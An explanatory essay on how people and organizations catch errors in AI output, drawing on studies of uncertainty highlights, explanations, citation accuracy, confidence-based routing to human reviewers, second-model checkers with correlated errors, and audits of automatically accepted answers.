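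Ignoring a poor signal wastes little. The greater danger is that people notice the highlights and then relax everywhere else.

Suppose the analyst reads all 100 figures and would catch eight of the ten errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 95% of the errors in highlighted figures but only 60% of the errors elsewhere, because the other figures now look safer. On average, they catch 8.8 errors with the strong highlights, which mark eight of the ten, and 7.4 with the weak highlights, which mark four. The weak highlights therefore lead them to catch fewer errors than they would with no highlights.

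More generally, let s be the share of errors that the signal marks. Let d₀ be the detection rate without a signal, and dₘ and dᵤ the detection rates for marked and unmarked outputs. If the user looks at everything, a signal increases the number of errors caught only if

s · dₘ + (1 − s) · dᵤ > d₀.

In this example, the signal must mark more than 57% of the errors. The harm comes entirely from the analyst checking unmarked figures less carefully. If the analyst checked them as carefully as before, even the weak highlights would raise the number of errors caught to 8.6. Omissions are never marked, so a user who concentrates on highlights becomes more likely to miss them.

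The experiments give mixed evidence on how often people relax in this way. In the translation study, the Dutch translators fit the pattern, as those who saw highlights changed 6% to 8% of the unmarked text and those who didn't changed 11% to 12% of it. The Italian translators did the opposite, changing 8% to 14% with highlights and 3% to 4% without. These shares are calculated from the paper's published ratios. Each group had only three translators, so personal habits could account for much of the difference. Fewer changes also don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since some edits are matters of taste.

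In the programming study, highlights that showed earlier edits appear to have changed how people treated the marked code but not the rest. Programmers left 87% of the unmarked code unchanged when they saw these highlights, and 79% of all code when there were no highlights. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 79% includes the faulty pieces that most needed changing. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that, without those pieces, it would also be about 87%.

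In one programming task, the code was supposed to convert a number to base 7, and the highlights marked a single unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the code pass the supplied tests, but the code still failed in a case they didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights deleted the zero but missed the remaining error, as did two of the 11 without highlights. The three took 6.8 minutes on average, and the two took 7.5. The highlights may have encouraged people to stop early, but five people are far too few to tell.

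Kim and colleagues also found no clear signs that hedging some answers made people trust the unhedged ones too much. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge gave the correct answer 33% of the time. People who saw impersonal hedges on other answers did equally well on wrong answers without a hedge. Those who saw first-person hedges gave the correct answer 44% of the time, perhaps because their doubt carried over from the hedged answers.

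In the medical experiment, word-level shading made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Most words in a typical answer have high probabilities and so get little or no shading. Readers can easily assume that unmarked words have been checked, which may make the whole answer look safe. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level cues reassure people, though they did not test this explanation.

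## Whether explanations and sources help people find errors

AI systems often give reasons for an answer or link to the pages it came from. If wrong answers tend to come with odder reasons or weaker sources than right ones, these can help users decide which answers to doubt. Reasons and sources can also make each check easier by showing users exactly what to look at.

Making checks faster can save more time than highlighting likely errors well. Suppose the assistant shows, beside each of the analyst's 100 figures, the part of the page it came from, cutting each check from six minutes to two. Checking everything then takes 200 minutes and redoing the ten wrong figures takes another 100, for a total of 300, compared with 440 for the strong highlights, which marked eight of the ten errors. The analyst could even ignore those highlights, because the break-even error rate for two-minute checks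 is 1.8%, and even the unhighlighted figures are wrong 2.5% of the time.

But quick checks save time overall only if they catch enough of the errors. If the two-minute check catches only half of them, the total rises to 850 minutes, compared with 700 for six-minute checks that catch everything. The two-minute check has to catch more than about 64% of the errors to bring the total below 700.

### Reasons that persuade either way

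Researchers long hoped that a bad explanation would alert people to a bad answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. The AI models were primitive by current standards, but the researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The match matters because when an AI is far better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it improves their results, so those results can't show whether they understood the explanation.

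Everyone who had AI help saw a recommended answer and a confidence percentage. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words in a review that most influenced the AI. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without AI help, 89% with the recommendation and percentage, and 88% when they also saw the AI's highlights. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results in any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right.

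The researchers wrote the explanations for the admission test themselves. They gave each wrong option a short argument, similar in length and tone to the argument for the right one. A reader who couldn't solve the problem had little reason to find one argument stranger than another. Language models can also write such arguments for whatever answer they have given.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's prediction when it was wrong about a review raised people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. If so, the explanations helped most with errors that people could have caught without them.

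### Reasons that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path.

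An explanation can accurately show what influenced an AI's answer without giving the reader enough to check it. Suppose a film review starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, and an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. Even if the praise did influence the AI, the reader has to read the whole review to know whether the label is right. For other questions, a highlighted sentence may be enough. If someone asks where Einstein was born, they can confirm the answer from a sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm.

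On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through the maze proves that a path exists, even if the AI guessed "yes" and drew the path afterwards.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in only five. In all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three they also did so when given only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, which makes such a clear pattern easier to find.

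One of those five tests varied how much work an explanation saved. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted. In mazes measuring 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and gave more correct answers.

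The researchers attribute this to how much effort the explanation saves. Following a path through a small maze takes about as much effort as solving it, but in a large maze it takes much less. The form of the explanation also mattered. The same path written out as "left, up, right" and so on was no better than no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. In a separate experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

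Errors were easier to spot in these mazes than in most office work. Every wrong exit came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, whereas a faulty legal argument may contain no obviously invalid step. Fok and Weld point out that even in a maze, a valid path proves the answer right, but a path through a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because a valid path may still exist.

A small change in the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a valid path to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. A manager who asks an AI for the cheapest supplier has the same problem, because a genuine quote from the recommended supplier doesn't show that the others charge more.

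### Whether written reasoning exposes errors

Current language models can explain almost any answer at length. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes error verifiability, a measure of how well these explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

Counting how often readers judge correctly would be misleading, because a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether readers judge it correctly without seeing a justification. A good justification should have a different effect in each group.

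| | Reader was correct without the justification | Reader was mistaken without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Keep the reader's trust | Remove an unfounded doubt |
| Wrong answer | Keep the reader's doubt | Expose the error |

They then measure the share of correct judgments that readers make with the justification in each group, and take the plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP).

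The first two terms cover right answers that the reader had accepted (TP) or rejected (FN) without a justification. The last two cover wrong answers that the reader had rejected (TN) or accepted (FP). Someone who accepts everything gets 1 on both terms for right answers and 0 on both terms for wrong answers, so v_bal is 0.5. If every justification led to a correct judgment, v_bal would be 1.

In the human test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style math problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the problem and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each condition had 152 judgments, so the difference is only four judgments, too small to show that justifications do harm. The results also give no sign that justifications helped these students, who had passed a placement test and could work on the problems themselves.

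Language models acting as readers benefited much more. When they had to judge immediately, they were correct 55% of the time with the answer alone and 85% with the justification. They also reached 85% without the justification if they could reason briefly first. Justifications seem to help most the readers who haven't worked on the problem, who are also the ones who save time by using AI.

Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers for the rest of the study, because their judgments agreed moderately well with the students'. Across seven models and five sets of math and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to score lowest on verifiability. A similar pattern appeared during the training of the small model Tulu 3.1. At one stage, readers given justifications recognized 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that they had accepted without them. After the model was trained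 further on which of two replies was preferable, that share fell to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing.

Another possible explanation is that a better model no longer makes the easy mistakes, and those it still makes may be harder to see however it explains them. The study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, readers find a smaller share of the remaining errors, though a more accurate model may still leave fewer undetected errors in total.

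Changing the style of the justifications didn't reliably help. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in simpler words or in a more formal tone lowered the score on grade-school math for all three models tested. Hedging only the justifications a model was least confident in was usually little better than hedging all of them or none.

Two methods did help, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For math, a language model compared the solution with several alternative solutions and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 but didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version marked the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

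These gains come mainly from telling readers what to doubt, so the methods share the weaknesses of other signals, such as missing errors that a model repeats. Someone with access to a stronger fact-checking model could also have asked that model the original question. The researchers didn't test whether either method helps people.

### The document, the passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three aids on a task much like the analyst's. They gave 162 people tables of details from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that ordinary search software picked as the closest match to the entry's wording. The third saw an explanation written by a language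 model.

The table gives the average time per judgment and the share of entries that people accepted. The other columns are calculated from the reported acceptance and accuracy, so they are approximate.

| Aid | Seconds per judgment | Entries accepted | Wrong entries caught | Right entries rejected | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 72% | 74% | 9% | 17 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33 | 65% | 81% | 16% | 26 |
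| AI explanation | 25 | 87% | 40% | 2% | 17 |

The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. Overall accuracy was 86% with the full article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with explanations, differences that were not statistically significant. But the groups made very different mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every entry, so they were usually right about the correct entries but missed about 60% of the wrong ones. They worked almost twice as fast as people with the full article but caught no more errors per hour, and they were just as confident in their judgments.

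Suppose the three aids worked this way for the analyst, and checking a figure against the full document took six minutes. Checking all 100 figures, including redoing right figures rejected by mistake, would take a total of about 1,070 minutes with the document, 890 with retrieved passages and 1,100 with explanations. Finding every figure by hand takes 1,000 minutes. Only the passages would make the AI worth using, and even that estimate may be optimistic, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer.

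The explanations were biased towards defending the answers because the prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model still explained why some wrong entries were wrong, but a system asked to look for faults might have done better. The result therefore applies best to a chatbot defending an answer it has already given. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the tables, and professionals might be harder to persuade.

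The choice of aid mattered little for short entries such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with retrieved paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Readers can use the three retrieved paragraphs to confirm what an entry includes, but those paragraphs may lack information the entry should have included.

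### How often citations hold up

A citation can help a user confirm a claim quickly if the cited page supports it. If the page doesn't support it, the claim may still be true, and the user has to look elsewhere to find out.

Suppose the analyst takes two minutes to open and read a cited page, and another ten to find the figure by hand if the page doesn't support it. If 94% of the citations hold up, checking all 100 figures takes 260 minutes. If only 60% do, it takes 600, still much less than the 1,000 needed to find every figure by hand. Even unreliable citations can therefore save time, provided the user opens them. The calculation assumes that a figure is correct whenever the cited page supports it, but a genuine quote may contain a figure from the wrong column, or the page may be out of date.

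Estimates of how often citations support the claims attached to them vary widely. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested research reports written by 14 models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026, in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

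When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a user who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the problem.

These figures may be too low because an AI judge made the decisions and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher figures on another benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a third test, built from real requests, the best system scored 65% for citation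 quality.

AI answers sometimes don't cite the source of a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Search results supported most of what the systems wrote, but some claims came from pages the system had found but not cited. Someone checking such a claim against the cited pages would waste time and might reject a correct statement.

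The same study gives a reason not to treat sources as a sign of accuracy. The researchers sent 1,000 identical prompts to four models, which decided for themselves when to search the web. An AI judge rated every model's answers as less factually accurate on prompts where it searched than on prompts where it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 3.3 out of 5 when it searched and 4.4 when it didn't. On the same prompt, searching usually improved the answer, though not for Claude. The gap probably exists because models search when questions are harder, so an answer with links may be more doubtful than one without.

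### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A claim can also mislead even when the cited page supports it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions more definite than the evidence allows. In one example, an AI report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than the main rival method. One paper it cited found that people rated token-based images from the paper's own model higher than a rival's, but it also included a test on which that model did worse.

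For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for evidence against it. An AI judge then rated how overstated the conclusion was on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant materially overstated. About a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 were materially overstated, compared with about half from Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85% and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 was among the least prone to overstatement, although it opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

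For users, this is much like an omission. A user who opened the page cited beside the claim would find support for it, because the missing evidence is further down the page or in another source.

### Whether people open the sources

In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most commonly reported ways of checking an answer, and asking the AI for its confidence was among the least common. What people do may differ from what they report. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine AI systems and asked them to evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The click rate was only about 12% even for ChatGPT, whose references got the most attention. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

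Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, and the rate also depends on the task. In the medical experiment with three uncertainty displays, people had to give their own answers, and those who saw no display clicked links in more than half of the AI's answers.

Effort is an obstacle to checking. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would probably not check a source when in a rush because of the "extra work". Interviewees preferred excerpts from a source to bare links, and the CSIRO experiment suggests that excerpts speed up checking without making people less likely to catch errors.

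Citations that nobody opens may still make an answer more persuasive. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI even when those sources were wrong or invented. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people comparing AI answers preferred those with more citations. But in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw source icons without links did not rate answers as significantly more accurate than people who saw no indicator did.

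Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when they could rely on the AI, but still accepted some of its wrong answers.

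## Using confidence to decide which cases a person sees

An organization can have software, rather than the user, choose which answers to check. The software applies Chow's rule, accepting every answer whose confidence is above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Users then can't ignore the confidence signal or spend time on answers that are almost certainly right. But they also can't notice something odd in an answer they never see, so a confident error goes straight into the finished work.

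If software used the strong highlights to choose which 20 figures the analyst sees, the analyst might check them more reliably, because 40% would be wrong instead of 10%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. With the weak highlights, six of the ten errors would be among the 80 figures the analyst never sees.

### Letting people judge the uncertain cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this arrangement on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time, in mid-2024. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

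People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but they did well on different statements. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following GPT-4o was no better than tossing a coin. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on statements marked 100% than on those marked 50%, yet still overruled the AI too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

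The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five on 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI if its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
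| AI if its estimate is below about 40% or above about 67%, otherwise people | The same average for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | No estimate for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The two arrangements with automatic decisions were the most accurate and took less than half as much of people's time. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements left to them made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

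For every 100 statements, the best arrangement led to 1.6 fewer errors than accepting every GPT-4o answer and took 33 minutes of people's time. That is about 21 minutes per error avoided, so the arrangement is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 21 minutes of a person's time.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues considered a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own with web access. They estimated that having people decide only Sol's uncertain cases, 13.9% of the total, would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and that having people decide every case after seeing Sol's estimates would lower it to 83.0%.

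The improvement is tiny, but it takes very little work. If people took as long per statement as before, they would spend about ten minutes per 100 statements, or roughly half an hour per error avoided. That could still be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences.

These figures are projections, because the researchers did not test new participants with Sol. The answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors they examined, so Sol's real error rate may be much lower than 13.6%. The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement, and specialists with more time might add more.

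### Several people and better evidence

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a larger benefit from sending a similar share of cases to people. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that verdict.

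The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. The 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the people on 71.3%, so using the people's answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, although a range of other thresholds also improved accuracy.

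It also took a lot of work. At the raters' pace, five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours and correct about 30 errors. That is two hours per error, the same amount of time the analyst loses when an error is missed.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. When the AI showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much and did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

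In a later round, raters from the same pool were more practiced, and the evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were with no help. Sending the sentences the AI was uncertain about to unaided people still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had seen. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 were in the 1,638 sentences accepted automatically, an error rate of 7.6%. That is above the analyst's break-even rate of about 5.5%, so the analyst would have to check those sentences too.

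### One reader or two

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI replaced some human checks but never all of them. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

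*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. The average scan therefore needed about 1.1 readings instead of two, or 45% fewer. An early analysis found a similar fall in reading workload, 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result.

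The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening met that standard. The 12% reduction described in news reports could easily be due to chance.

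Because the trial introduced risk scores and marks together, it can't show which of them helped radiologists find more cancers. The marks may have made up for the missing second reader. The trial also doesn't show that a program could safely leave low-risk scans unread. For the analyst, the equivalent of the trial's approach would be a quick check of most figures and a thorough check of the rest.

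*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, describes a trial that comes closer to full automation. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). Radiologists also read the same scans, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

Software can also choose which parts of a case a person assesses. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of each of about 3,400 machine learning papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, and a rule chose which human assessments to add. With only 20% to 30% of the human assessments, they could predict a paper's final score about as well as with all of them. The simplest version of the rule resembles the analyst's cost rule in that it treats a human assessment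 as more useful when the aspect strongly affects the final score and the AI's assessment leaves a lot of doubt about that aspect.

### A second AI as the checker

Software can ask a second model to check each answer and send a person only the ones it flags, instead of relying on the first model's confidence in its own answers. The time this saves depends on how many errors the second model catches and how many correct answers it flags.

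*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both rates on references to scientific papers, some real and others invented or altered. More than half of the references in the test were faulty, far more than in most real documents. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are faulty.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
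|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 223 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 97% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 65% |

The last checker is a program that looks up references in databases and passes only the unresolved ones to a language model. Its results probably overstate how well it works, because its developers built the lookup program alongside the test. Still, a database contains information that a model working from memory may lack. Letting a model search databases freely worked less well. GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references this way, but it also flagged 48% of the correct ones, up from 41% without the databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

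Flagged cases can be worth checking even when most of them are false alarms. Suppose a checker with Opus's rates reviewed the analyst's figures and only 2% of the figures were wrong. About 11% of the flagged figures would be wrong, which is above the break-even rate of 5.5%. Checking the flagged figures would bring the total to 142 minutes, compared with 240 for checking nothing. The flags would stop being worth following up only if the error rate across all the figures fell below about 1%.

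A false alarm does more harm if nobody reviews it. In 2026, the organizers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, used an automated checker to look for invented references and rejected papers in which these were confirmed. They reported a significant rate of false alarms, so without the confirmation step they would have rejected honest authors' papers too.

Results in finance vary even more between models. In *FinVerBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, found all 62 errors planted in financial statements and flagged none of the 43 clean ones. Four other models wrongly flagged between 21% and 84% of the clean statements. Their arithmetic was usually correct, but they treated harmless differences in simplified statements as accounting errors. Sonnet's false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, because the test included only 43 clean statements.

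### When both models are wrong

A second model is no help with an error that it also makes. Let a and b be the shares of false claims that two models wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share of false claims both accept is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, five times as often. If the more accurate model is wrong only where the other is also wrong, it rises to 5%, and comparing their answers reveals none of the more accurate model's errors.

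Different models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, which may share training data and methods, and between more accurate models from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key or from one especially tempting wrong option, since either would lead good models to the same answer.

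Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

By this calculation, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where a unanimous vote would have looked like strong confirmation.

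Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from another company helps. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's accuracy also matters, so a less accurate model from another family may be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same family.

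*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit in a small experiment with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions caught 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

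A second AI may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different type. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two specialized "decision models" at grading against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases between the two types helped little.

Software can find some shared errors without access to the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The test therefore finds few errors in a model that rarely contradicts itself, even if that model is often wrong.

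### Setting the threshold on local data

An organization can't safely copy a threshold from another organization, even if the AI's confidence is calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for combining calibrated yes-or-no predictions can be less accurate than the worst of the people or systems involved, unless it always follows the same one except when a prediction is made with complete certainty.

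Suppose an AI is 80% confident about 100 cases and correct on 80 of them. On the other 20, a person is 70% confident of the opposite answer. A rule that follows whoever is more confident will get all 20 wrong. The AI's confidence is accurate on average, but not for the cases where the person disagrees. The person can also be calibrated overall, if they are wrong often enough in other cases.

The organization therefore needs a set of its own cases, with reliable answers, that both the AI and its staff have judged. It should use some of these cases to choose the threshold and others to test it, so that the estimated benefit doesn't depend on a lucky choice. A conformal method can limit the average error rate, but it doesn't show whether the staff would do any better on the cases they receive.

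A threshold can also become outdated when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave the top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer selects the same scans. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%, so under the trial's rule more than half would still have gone to a single reader.

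Staff also change, as the raters in Google DeepMind's study did with practice. An organization can watch for sudden changes in the share of cases below the threshold, which requires no extra checking. But that share can stay the same while the model becomes confidently wrong about a new kind of document.

### Auditing the accepted cases

The organization can learn how many errors it is accepting only if someone checks a random sample of the accepted cases. The cases that people already review can't be used for this estimate, because they are the ones in which the AI was least confident. An auditor who picks suspicious cases from the accepted ones may find more errors but can't use them to estimate the error rate.

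Suppose the analyst's firm accepts 80 figures per batch using the strong highlights and audits four of them at random. The audits take 24 minutes per batch, a small part of the 260 minutes the highlights save. At the expected error rate of 2.5%, the firm will find about five errors in 50 batches. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5.3%, just under the break-even rate. If a software update raised the rate to 10%, the firm would find an error every two or three batches instead of every ten.

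These calculations assume that auditors catch every error, but errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Auditors could instead find each figure themselves without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two. That would take ten minutes per figure instead of six, but would keep them from agreeing with the AI out of habit.

### Who answers for an unchecked error

A person who reviews only the cases below the confidence threshold isn't responsible for errors in the cases they never see. That responsibility has to rest with whoever decides that answers above the threshold need no check.

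The person who sets the confidence threshold knows roughly how many errors will get through. If each batch has two wrong figures among those accepted automatically, a firm that runs 50 batches a year will accept about 100 wrong figures. Someone at the firm should approve that number, receive the audit results and have the authority to raise the threshold or stop automatic acceptance. They should also bear some of the loss when an error harms a client, since otherwise they have a reason to accept too many figures unchecked.

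An organization could avoid the problem by requiring a person to make every decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer this in some fields. In their experiment, it would have lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3% and more than doubled the time people spent. Some institutions might reasonably accept the lower accuracy and extra time to have a person who can explain each decision.

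A low average error rate is also no comfort to someone harmed by an error that nobody looked for. If only one radiologist reads a woman's scan and misses her cancer, she may reasonably ask whether a second would have seen it.

But thorough human checking also misses errors. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists working without AI missed about 26% of the cancers, a larger share than screening with AI missed. In Germany, where two radiologists also read each scan, screening detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time of the scan.

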